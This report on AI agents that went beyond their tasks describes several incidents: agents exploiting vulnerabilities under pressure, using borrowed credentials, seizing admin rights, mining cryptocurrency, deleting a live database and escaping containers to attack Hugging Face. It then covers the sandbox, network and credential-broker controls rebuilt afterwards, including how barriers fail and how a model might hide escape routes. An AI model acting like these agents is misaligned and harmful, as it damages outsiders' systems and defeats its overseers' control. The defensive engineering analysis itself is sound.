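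None of the standing instructions mentioned security or hacking, but they did push hard for results. In the wiki system, a lead agent gave work to an analyst agent. Irregular told the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and instructed it to have its analysts work creatively around obstacles. Irregular considers such wording normal, because developers use it to make agents finish more of their tasks.

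The analyst at first apologised and reported that only administrators could open the page. The lead agent then claimed that the board was furious and ordered the analyst to use every exploit and vulnerability, which it did. No person had asked for an attack, and according to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*, there was no evidence of a furious board.

Irregular thinks the error messages contributed to the behaviour. A typical employee would stop at an "access denied" page, while a security researcher would look more closely, and models have learned from text written by both. This is plausible, but Irregular did not run the same jobs without the messages or without the urgent instructions, so its experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

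They also can't show how common the behaviour is. Irregular doesn't name the models or say how many there were, though the Irish Examiner reports that they came from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic. The online summary of Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* mentions only "a meaningful fraction of runs". In the full report, the backup agent was very likely to refuse once the antivirus had blocked the file, and the agents writing the post refused in most runs.

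The requests in two of the three scenarios came from someone with bad intentions. The user who wanted the agents to post the password falsely claimed that management had approved it and that the company would otherwise lose money. Nobody told the agents to evade the filter, but this scenario mainly tests whether a dishonest user can get an agent's help. The wiki scenario is closer to honest work, but the user still wanted something the agent had no right to read.

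Irregular's fictional company left an administrator password in a script the backup agent could open, which Irregular itself calls bad practice. This makes it hard to accept Irregular's claim that the company did everything right by conventional standards, including least privilege. When the agent first tried to turn off the antivirus, the server refused because the agent's account lacked the rights. That barrier held until the agent found the password, so the scenario supports applying conventional controls properly more than it shows that they no longer work.

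### Two broken tasks in OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's examples come from training tasks that nobody had designed to tempt an agent. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access and couldn't open them, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to reach the files through the shared package service, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed. More than two months later, agents used the same service to reach Hugging Face.

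In a related case on May 13, an agent needed a protein database file and had permission to browse the web through OpenAI's controlled cache. When public searches failed, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face. It then looked for the file there using a Hugging Face user's token that was already exposed online. The worked example describes almost exactly this use of a borrowed credential.

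Another agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on a local machine. The instructions required the post's updated time to be noon on April 22, 2025, but the interface had no way to set a time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights and changed the time directly. This harmed no outsiders, and one could read the instruction as permission to change the time somehow, but hardly as permission to take over the machine.

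The agent earned a reward for this. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. The team behind ROME, an Alibaba model for software work, started from a simple version of the method, which they set out in *Let It Flow* (2025) before refining it:

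∇J = E[R(τ) ∇ log π(τ)].

Here τ is one complete attempt, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability that the model produces it. The term ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to adjust the model to make that attempt more likely, E is the average over attempts, and ∇J is the resulting adjustment. The reward multiplies the term for the whole attempt, so if the scorer checks only the time on the post, training makes the steps that gained administrator rights more likely along with everything else the agent did.

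Broken tasks make this much worse. Suppose an agent leaves the intended route in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, and only success earns a reward.

| Success rate of the intended route | Share of rewarded attempts that went out of bounds |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1% |
| 5% | About 11% |
| 0% | 100% |

When a task is impossible to complete as intended, training can reward only unintended behaviour. The spreadsheet agent's attempt failed, so it presumably earned no reward, but any later agent that succeeded at the same task would have earned one.

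OpenAI's records fit this explanation. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of models in training and found that agents increasingly probed and exploited their environments during one of the runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack, especially when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that at the scale of its training it can't ensure that every problem is solvable in the intended way.

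Most of the cheating OpenAI found was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites. OpenAI also notes that a hidden shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants, which makes it hard to separate good shortcuts from bad ones in training. Persistence is sometimes wanted too. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Claude worked through 650 failed ideas on the way to a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematics problem. A developer who punished every search for an alternative route would lose results like that.

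OpenAI is the only source for these examples, since the outside investigation described in Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* (2026) left them out. The published trend also covers only part of one run. But OpenAI has little reason to invent evidence that its own training encouraged the behaviour, and this evidence is a more direct reply to Newport than Irregular's. OpenAI describes using the package service to get online as one example of a habit that developed during training. At least some of the tasks that rewarded such habits had nothing to do with hacking, so the instruction to attack cannot fully explain what happened in July.

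### ROME and the computing power it diverted

The ROME team learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, and the firewall's timestamps matched training episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

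The agent opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let that machine connect back in. The team also found the agent mining cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

The team calls these acts "instrumental side effects", an awkward term because instrumental acts serve the objective, unlike side effects. Mining occupied processors and produced money the agent had no known use for. Omohundro's argument about resources doesn't explain why an agent would use computing power for something unrelated to a coding task.

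The training rule may explain this behaviour. If one reward applies to a whole attempt, a useless step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as a useful one, so strange habits can survive as long as they don't prevent success. The team does not show that this happened. In its account of the incident, it does not report the number of episodes or reproduce the tasks or logs, so outsiders can't check whether the connection or the mining served some purpose the team missed.

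The Irish Examiner reports a similar case from Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, who investigated an agent at a Californian company in 2025. The agent attacked other parts of the network to get more computing power, and a business-critical system collapsed. In this case, the extra computing power may well have helped the agent do its work. But the account is weak evidence because it is one investigator's brief description and doesn't identify the company or the task.

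The outside connection started from within, so filters on incoming traffic could not stop it. Whatever the reason for ROME's behaviour, a default-deny rule on outbound access would have blocked the connection.

### PocketOS and a gym's waiting list

In both deployed cases, customers were using the products for everyday jobs. The PocketOS agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, wrote soon after the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix the credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, then looked for a token that would let it do so. The deletion took nine seconds, which left programmers no time for the supervision Newport expects of them.

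When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that nobody had requested. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw claims based on what Claude said it believed. A better reason to think the agent deleted the live database by mistake is that doing so did nothing to repair a credential in the test copy.

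Railway, the company that hosted the database, confirms most of this. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* also says that the token came from a file on the customer's machine and that the agent chose deletion by itself. The two accounts differ on who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full authority, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating tokens led customers towards the broadest. Railway has since recovered all the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

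Even if its guess about the test copy had been right, the agent would have exceeded its authority by deleting a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, with a token meant for web domains. It had decided to use that token before its mistake turned an unauthorised repair into a disaster.

In a smaller incident, made public in August 2026, an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book fitness classes. According to Axios, the agent found a flaw that let it book months beyond the gym's limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let customers cancel one another's places, and it cancelled a stranger's. A statement by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) treats this as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant. ASD adds that the agent could not undo the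 cancellation.

The story comes from what the man told ABC News, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* identifies him only as "Andrew". He had asked for a place in a class, which could hardly happen without moving somebody else down, but he had not asked for an attack on the booking system.

### Objective, resource and error

These cases, which people group together as agents "going rogue", include three kinds of behaviour. An agent may pursue its objective directly, through an act that would itself complete the task, as changing the post's time did. It may take a resource that is useful for a later step, such as a credential, network access or computing power. Or it may make a plain error, where the act has an effect that the agent did not expect and that does not help.

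One can find the error in a case by asking whether the agent would have done the same if it had known what would happen. The PocketOS agent would probably still have used the token, but it would not have chosen to delete the live database. One can tell whether a resource served the objective by asking what the agent could have done with it in the task. Internet access would have let the spreadsheet agent open the missing files, but for ROME the answer is unknown.

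| Case | What the agent was pursuing | Plain error | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's wiki | The restricted information, through administrator access | None apparent | The principle, in a staged setting with strong pressure |
| OpenAI's spreadsheet | Internet access, to get the missing files | None apparent | The principle |
| OpenAI's protein file | The file, through a stranger's token | None apparent | The principle |
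| OpenAI's timestamp | The required time, through administrator rights | None apparent | The expectation of unintended routes, though no adjacent system was involved |
| ROME | An outside connection and computing power, with no known use in the task | Unknown | Tighter outbound access |
| PocketOS: using the token | A means of fixing the credential mismatch | None needed to explain it | The principle |
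| PocketOS: losing the live database | Nothing that required it | A wrong guess about what the deletion would affect | Tighter access only |
| The gym's waiting list | A better place for the user | Possibly, since it could not undo the removal | The principle, weakly |

In the cases that support the principle, the agent had run into an obstacle, such as a locked page, a missing file or a credential that didn't work, and had access to something that offered a way past it. Designers can often predict these routes by asking what the agent would need if the intended method failed. They could not have predicted ROME's mining that way, which is a reason to block connections by default even where no route seems useful.

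A tired employee or a faulty script with the same token could have caused the loss of PocketOS's live database, so explaining it requires no theory about agents. But errors and instrumental routes make each other worse. An agent that borrows a token to go beyond its task makes its mistakes on systems where nobody expected it to be, rather than on those its operator prepared for it.

A weaker form of the objection still holds. Hacking tests give agents harder targets and fewer safeguards, and the worst of the ordinary cases, the deletion at PocketOS, was far smaller than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's training agents also ran without many of the protections in its products. We also have no reliable rate for the behaviour from the ordinary cases. PocketOS was one accident, and an unknown number of other coding jobs ended without incident. Wiedermann-Möller's experiment, in which instrumental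 behaviour was rare, is a better guide to how often a designer should expect it.

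## How test and training environments were rebuilt after the incidents

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. That day, it cut off outbound access for every job in the research environment where the agents had run, then brought jobs back one at a time under new controls. Anthropic stopped its outside partners' security tests of unreleased models until it had stricter rules for them, and AISI paused its highest-risk tests. By the end of August, all three had published what they were changing.

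All three organisations aim to ensure that, in OpenAI's description, taking over a single sandbox or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. They describe their designs in fairly general terms. METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents, publishes much more detailed documentation for Hawk, its own system for running tests. Hawk shows how controls of the same kind work and what trade-offs they involve, though not what the others built.

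### A separate machine for the agent's code

Many sandboxes are containers, which take little time and computing power to start because they share the kernel (the core of the operating system) of the machine they run on. A flaw in the kernel can let code in one container take over the whole machine. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, from iximiuz Labs, bluntly summarizes this as "Containers don't contain." A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still needs another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to get any further.

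On July 19, OpenAI's agents broke out of a container belonging to the package service. According to OpenAI, they used a publicly known kernel flaw to reach the machine underneath, then moved through connected systems. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code that a model writes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the requirement for stronger isolation to software that an agent could compromise by feeding it harmful output. Without that extension, the rule would not have covered the July 19 escape, because the agents escaped from the service's container rather than their own.

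Anthropic has moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation. It also has unreleased models try to break out of its virtual machines so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. AISI's toolkit already included a virtual-machine option for high-risk tests, and the agents it ran in July were inside virtual machines, but this didn't protect the people they contacted online. To protect outsiders, a virtual machine also needs a network barrier, like the one that blocked an OpenAI agent on July 9.

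Some tasks cannot use stronger isolation. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, none of Hawk's hardened options can give a sandbox access to a GPU, the kind of processor that AI research depends on. Tasks that need a GPU have to run in an ordinary container on the shared kernel, and METR suggests compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring or human approval. This gap is awkward because agents doing AI research are often very capable.

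### Blocking outbound traffic in more than one place

OpenAI's old sandboxes already blocked network access by default, with an exception for packages. The new design sets network limits on the sandbox and, independently, on the cluster around it. If an agent takes over its virtual machine and removes the limits there, the cluster's limits still apply. OpenAI also bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet through another system. This resembles Lampson's rule that anything a confined program can call must be confined too. At most, those jobs can use a service that stores copies of web pages, and only for work that needs it.

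Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It asks partners who run security tests to allow a single outside connection, to the API the test software uses to call the model. AISI used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, but its cyber ranges had open access. AISI is now adding such controls to the ranges, and its staff must justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default.

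A list of permitted websites does not restrict what the agent does on them. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a stricter setup, in which a proxy (a program that passes on network requests) lets the sandbox read from a permitted site but refuses most requests that would send something to it. On GitHub, for example, an agent can copy a project but cannot upload changes. Under a rule like this, AISI's agents could have downloaded their tools but would have found it very hard to open accounts or propose malicious code to a maintainer.

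The proxy protects outsiders from most direct interference, but METR acknowledges that the rule doesn't stop all of it or guarantee that no data leaves. A request to read a page can itself carry some information out, and nobody can be sure what a permitted site will do when it receives one.

### Removing shared services and keys

After the July attack, OpenAI removed the package service from the agents' environment. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services agents can reach, so that none offers an easier way around the network limits. Anthropic has also retired shared internal services and requires the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before they communicate. That check would make it harder for an agent that has taken over one service to impersonate another.

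Removing a shared service closes two routes that agents had at OpenAI, an indirect path to the internet and a message board. On July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Hawk starts a separate proxy for each run and blocks traffic between the sandboxes of different runs, so agents in different runs can't use a proxy to leave each other notes. They could still do so on a public website where they are allowed to write.

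Some indirect paths lie outside the sandbox. Several model providers offer web search or code execution that runs on the provider's own computers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. An engineer who checked every connection from the sandbox would not see this activity. METR advises testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package service, and some of the secrets they collected gave access to other systems. Anthropic now asks partners to keep the keys for calling the model outside the test environment. In Hawk, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes those calls, and Hawk rejects any test configuration that contains one of these keys.

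When an agent's task requires logging in to an outside site, Hawk's proxy can add the credential to the requests that a rule allows, so the agent can use the credential without seeing it. This is Hardy's idea of tying a permission to a particular use, and it means the agent has no key to post on a message board. But the proxy does not check every way of logging in, so an agent that finds someone else's key may still be able to use it on the pages that the rule permits.

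### Boundaries that the agent cannot change

A network rule is of little use if the agent can edit it. On July 19, after gaining administrator rights, OpenAI's agents set up components that accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed a small part of its research infrastructure. The company has since blocked the creation of such components and added controls to stop jobs, or services that an agent has taken over, from changing their own network limits.

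Hawk's strictest settings enforce the rules from outside the virtual machine, so an agent with complete control of the machine still can't widen its access. In one configuration, the machine has no network card, and all its traffic goes through a relay to the proxy. Only the settings for the whole test can grant internet access, so someone writing a task can't add it unnoticed. Hawk won't start a strict test if it can't provide the required isolation.

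Refusing to start a run when a required control is missing is as valuable as the control itself. Anthropic's test models got online because two companies were each mistaken about a setting, and the runs started anyway. With this safeguard, such a mistake only delays the run. It does not help if someone sets the wrong requirement.

Hawk's trusted program, however, has open internet access. It passes commands into the sandbox and reads the results, and METR acknowledges that an attacker who took control of it could still change a test's network rules. This makes the program an important target, and the security of the whole arrangement depends on how well it handles hostile output.

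### Three layers and one shared service

OpenAI wants several independent controls for each security objective, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. A small example shows how much depends on the word "independent". Suppose an agent's sandbox sits behind three barriers, and the agent can also fetch software from a package service:

agent → sandbox limits → cluster firewall → company gateway → internet

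agent → package service → internet

The package service's traffic crosses the same three barriers, but each has an exception that lets it through. Suppose each barrier fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose the package service has a weakness that lets an agent take it over in one run out of 50. In those runs the agent reaches the internet even if all three barriers work perfectly, because they all admit the service. The whole arrangement therefore fails in at least one run out of 50, which is 20,000 times the figure for the barriers alone. Making every barrier ten times more reliable would not change this.

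OpenAI could have kept a package service and still avoided most of the problem. If staff load the packages in advance, the firewall and the gateway no longer need exceptions for the service. An agent that takes it over is then still behind both of them. To get out, the agent has to get past the sandbox limits or take over the service, and then defeat the two remaining barriers:

(1 − 0.99 × 0.98) × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000003.

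Barriers can also fail together without sharing a service, for example because they run the same software or because a mistake in one setting was copied to all of them. Suppose that in 2% of runs a common weakness makes each barrier fail half the time, and that the barriers never fail otherwise. Each barrier still fails in 1% of runs, as before, but all three fail together in 0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.25% of runs.

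| Arrangement | Chance that the agent reaches the internet in one run |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers and no shared service | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same barriers with an exception for the package service | At least 1 in 50 |
| A package service with preloaded packages and no internet access | About 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers with a common weakness and no shared service | 1 in 400 |

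Barriers are less likely to share a weakness if they come from different suppliers and different teams manage them. They can still fail together, because a model skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in the firewall is also more likely to find one in the gateway.

The table also makes all four arrangements look safer than they are, because its figures assume that each run starts fresh. A zero-day that one agent finds and shares works in every later run until somebody fixes it, so the absolute figures matter less than the comparison between arrangements. An engineer with time to either add a fourth barrier or remove a shared exception should usually remove the exception.

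### Checking the seal before a run

Anthropic's new rules for partners address the failure in its own tests, where nobody had checked that the connection was closed. Partners have to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before each series of runs, they also have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants this done without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

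Having the model attempt an escape is a better test than reading the settings, because it can reveal a route the designer never thought of. But the test has to cover every machine in the exercise, since one of Anthropic's models got online through the machines it was supposed to attack. It also has to be repeated many times, because a model that fails to escape in 100 attempts could still have an escape rate of about 3% per attempt. At that rate, a partner that ran the evaluation 1,000 times might see 30 escapes. Anthropic therefore suggests that partners do this testing at length before a large evaluation.

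The attempts should also be long. The Anthropic runs that went wrong lasted many hours, and a model that spends 20 minutes looking for a way out will miss things it might find after a day of failing at its task.

METR says that Hawk doesn't yet try an escape or check the configuration automatically before a security test. Instead, METR tells users to read the final settings themselves and confirm that the permitted addresses are the ones they intended. This would catch an obvious mistake, provided users understand the settings and keep checking them even after many runs.

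### Confirming that the task can be done

Anthropic and AISI now check that each task can be solved by the intended route, because several agents left the permitted route after it had stopped working. A few months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It returned the flagged environments to use only after repairing them. Some faulty environments still stayed in training too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

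A solvability check works well for tasks broken by a missing file or a wrong address. It helps less when a task is possible but far too hard for the model. Evaluators need such tasks to find the limits of a model's abilities, and having a working solution doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. After a day without progress, the agent may be as stuck as if the task were broken.

A task can also break halfway through, as it did for the two Anthropic models that lost contact with their targets. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, who teaches engineering at the University of Illinois. He says OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it goes on. Testers should reassess the risks whenever the agent acquires a new ability, and decide again which tools it may use and whether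 the task should continue.

To apply this to solvability, a simple program could check every few hours that the target is still running and that the intended route still leads to it. This would have caught both of Anthropic's cases.

### Testing the boundary continuously

An environment that passes every check can develop a gap within days. OpenAI says these gaps often come from several changes that seem unrelated, or from someone changing a system without realising that it matters for security. Engineers call this configuration drift. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its boundaries regularly, automatic probes that check whether the controls still work, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

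Evidence from Anthropic suggests that drift and misconfiguration are common. Anthropic searched recent transcripts of its internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside resources. But it did find various mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes, and models had used them. None compromised systems outside the sandbox, and Anthropic was still fixing them at the end of August. It also uses software to review changes to its infrastructure before they take effect, which could catch a gap before an agent finds it.

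If an update adds a setting, Hawk rejects any task that uses it until METR has reviewed the setting. This guards against one source of drift by applying default deny to the configuration itself. It creates work for maintainers and will sometimes block a harmless test.

### Stopping a whole class of runs

In June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to its agents and let the test continue. OpenAI is now setting out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue is right, since a needless pause usually wastes only a few hours of computing.

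Finding everything that needs to stop can be difficult. On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere in the company. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all jobs using the family of models responsible. But on July 29, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that had been handling a small amount of traffic. OpenAI is now developing tools that can halt runs across the company by type of job, agent or evaluation task.

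The runs also have to end promptly once someone gives the order. Hawk can tear down a test immediately with a command, and it rejects any task whose settings would delay a sandbox's shutdown by more than 30 seconds.

Stopping a run does not remove what the agent has left behind. On July 19, agents powered by a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage instead of only removing the agents' accounts. AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what AISI's agents had left there, because AISI did not control the site.

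### What isolation costs

OpenAI's repairs delayed its training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Its strictest requirements apply to all security work and to its Astra models, whose hacking ability it thought might reach the "critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environment first, and many jobs were still waiting to move. Anthropic began a hardening effort in April that took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. It admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

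Everyday work also gets slower. One of Hawk's strict configurations records each program before it starts. On half a processor, METR measured a loop that started about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 in a looser configuration. Jobs that run many programs side by side lose much less speed. Some software, including the Chromium browser's built-in sandbox, doesn't work in certain hardened machines.

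Critics think some of the access OpenAI gave up was never necessary. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents didn't need a caching proxy, a service that fetches outside files and keeps copies. His point is strong for a fixed test such as ExploitGym, where staff could work out most of the required packages in advance. It is weaker for training, where a company may run a huge variety of tasks and can't easily predict what each will need.

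Isolation can also make the results of security tests misleading. A criminal who uses a model to attack a company can search the web, download tools and rent servers. If the model can do none of this in a test, it may score badly, and the developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI had allowed internet access for this reason, and it hopes its new controls will constrain agents while keeping the tests realistic.

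Preloaded tools and stored copies of web pages make up for part of the lost internet access, since much of what an attacker does online is reading and downloading. They don't help testers measure whether a model can deceive a person or exploit a website it has never seen. Testers can recruit volunteers and build imitation websites for that, but very convincing imitations bring back a problem from Anthropic's tests, in which models mistook the real internet for a simulation. An agent that has met hundreds of realistic fake companies has some reason to think the next company it meets is fake too.

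Anthropic may make an exception when a test of an unreleased model requires internet access. It works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This monitoring protects outsiders less than a closed connection does, because no one can stop the agent until it has started doing something wrong. It seems acceptable for a test in which the agent mostly reads public pages. For a test that instructs the agent to attack something, the AISI case is a reason to insist on a barrier that limits what the agent can send.

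The cost may also limit who can do the testing. OpenAI says it wants to tighten monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting while preserving the value of independent evaluation. A large company can afford a hardened cluster and staff on call day and night, but a university group may not be able to. If the new requirements drove small evaluators out, fewer outsiders would check developers' claims. Shared systems such as Hawk could reduce the cost, although an institution still needs people who can run them.

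### The case that containment must eventually fail

All these controls assume that people can build a barrier the agent will not get through. Some researchers expect that to stop being true as models improve. Their best argument is that testing gives little reason to trust a barrier once the agent is much better at finding flaws than all the testers. Engineers search for flaws, have other people and programs do the same, and fix what they find. When they find nothing more, they have some reason to trust the barrier, but only if the testers are at least roughly as good as the agent. Otherwise, the barrier may still have flaws that only the agent can find.

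The agent also needs only one route, while the designers have to close them all. And no purely technical barrier covers the people who run the system. They read the agent's output and act on it, so a sufficiently persuasive agent could convince someone to give it access. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes a researcher who expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safeguards would stop working.

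More persistent agents may also need stronger barriers, since a barrier that stops one attempt may not withstand two days of attempts. OpenAI says that its previous models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it.

Mills reported on November 24, 2026 that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI had described unreleased models that had become "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

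This account is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous and the article doesn't say which barriers failed, how often, or whether the models ran in the rebuilt environments. It also treats containment and control as one problem, although a model that can't be trusted may still be unable to escape its sandbox. But there are many sources, and neither company denied their claims in its published reply. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

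The usual reply is that an imperfect barrier can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose an agent would escape from a poor sandbox in one run out of 100 and from a good one in one run out of 10,000. Over 1,000 independent runs, at least one escape is almost certain with the poor sandbox, but has only about a 10% chance with the good one. Barriers also delay agents. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents before they could get into its main database, so it didn't matter whether they could have broken in a month later.

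Defenders have the source code and the configuration, and they can use the best available models to look for flaws before an agent does. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Defenders can also remove a component, such as a package service, so that an agent can't exploit any flaw in it, known or unknown.

This reply is weakest for the newest model, which engineers must first run in an environment that only people and weaker models have checked. Anthropic partly addresses this by having unreleased models attack their own sandboxes, but that works only if the model tries its best and reports everything it finds. A model could leave a route out of its report to use later, so the check is most reliable for the models that engineers have the least reason to fear.

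Better containment can also encourage people to take more risks. If a new sandbox makes escape a tenth as likely in each run, and a company responds by running 20 times as many agents, it should expect twice as many escapes as before. The same happens if a company trusts the sandbox enough to train a much more dangerous model than it otherwise would.

The reply is a good argument for building barriers, and the incidents support it, since network limits did stop some of what the agents attempted. It does not establish that a company can safely run any model as long as the sandbox is good enough. AISI wrote in its own incident report that "no organisation's defences remain sufficient indefinitely". A 10% chance of escape may be tolerable when the likely result is a few stolen test answers, but not when the model could do lasting damage on a large scale. The company would then need some other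 reason to believe that running the model was safe, or would have to wait.

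## Permissions enforced outside the model in deployed agents

A deployed agent usually can't do its job in a sealed environment. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists databases, code repositories and financial software among the systems that companies connect agents to. Companies often make these connections so that the agent can change something. Cutting the connection would remove most of the benefit along with the risk.

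A list of permitted destinations is also too coarse, because a request to add a web domain and a request to delete a database may go to the same hosting company. The designer needs a mechanism that can distinguish between the two requests.

### What an agent can work out and what it may do

Williams separates capability from authority. Capability covers what the model can work out, for instance that a password in a script would open a server. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the resources that a person or program may access and the effects it may produce. A new model may be much more capable than the last one without gaining any authority, because someone else sets its authority.

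Users normally state a goal and let the agent choose the operations, so its permissions are hard to set in advance. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to one recipient. Reading the records, passing them to an outside analysis service, giving the draft to another agent for review and emailing the result each need a separate decision, because permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it anywhere.

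Many agents work without any such separation. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) says they get the worst kind of credential, "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". A bearer secret works for anyone who holds it, as the PocketOS token did. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, adds that people commonly give agents their own passwords and that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

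### A request through a credential broker

A credential broker is a separate program that controls access to credentials and decides, for each request, whether to use one on the agent's behalf. Suppose PocketOS had put a broker between its coding agent and its hosting company, then asked the agent to add a web domain to the test copy of its product. The request would go as follows.

1. The agent starts with an identity of its own, which proves which agent it is, but with no credential for the hosting company.
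2. It asks the broker to add the domain to the test copy.
3. The broker compares the request with the task. It allows this one, but it would refuse to delete a volume or touch the live product, whatever reason the agent gave.
4. The broker obtains a credential that covers this operation and lasts for a minute or so, and uses it to make the call.
5. It returns the result to the agent without the credential, and records the request in a log that the agent can't change.
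6. The credential expires. If the agent needs something else, it has to ask again.

Published designs differ in the credentials they let agents hold. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), each agent has a token that works only with that agent's identity, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. The broker checks every tool call independently of the model, and revoking a token also revokes any that the agent has passed to helpers. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), agents hold no standing credentials. Temporary credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period it supports.

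A short credential lifetime limits theft and later reuse but does little to prevent misuse. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a 60-second credential with full authority would have allowed it. The protection in the example comes from the third step, where the broker checks what the request would do.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a working broker in the web version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent's sandbox contains a credential that works only with a proxy outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload code to GitHub, the proxy checks this credential and the content of the request, including whether the code is going to the branch (the line of development) that the user configured. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass, much as Hawk's proxy does for test agents.

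| Route | With a broker |
|---|---|
| Using the task's credential for a different operation | Closed, if the broker checks the operation and its target |
| Keeping a credential for later or giving it to other agents | Closed, or open only until the credential expires |
| Using a credential left in a file or a public dataset | Open, unless the network blocks connections that bypass the broker |
| Exploiting a flaw in a service the agent may use | Open |
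| Doing harm with a permitted operation | Open |
| Taking over the broker | Open, and worth more to an agent than any single credential |

The third row is the one that mattered at PocketOS, where adding a broker would have changed nothing if the token had stayed in its file. A team that installs a broker also has to find and remove the credentials it is meant to replace, which is tedious and easy to do incompletely.

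Restrictions can also be lost before a request reaches the service. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service would accept that credential and deliver the summary to Bob as well. The mail service, or a component that handles the request before it, has to check the recipient.

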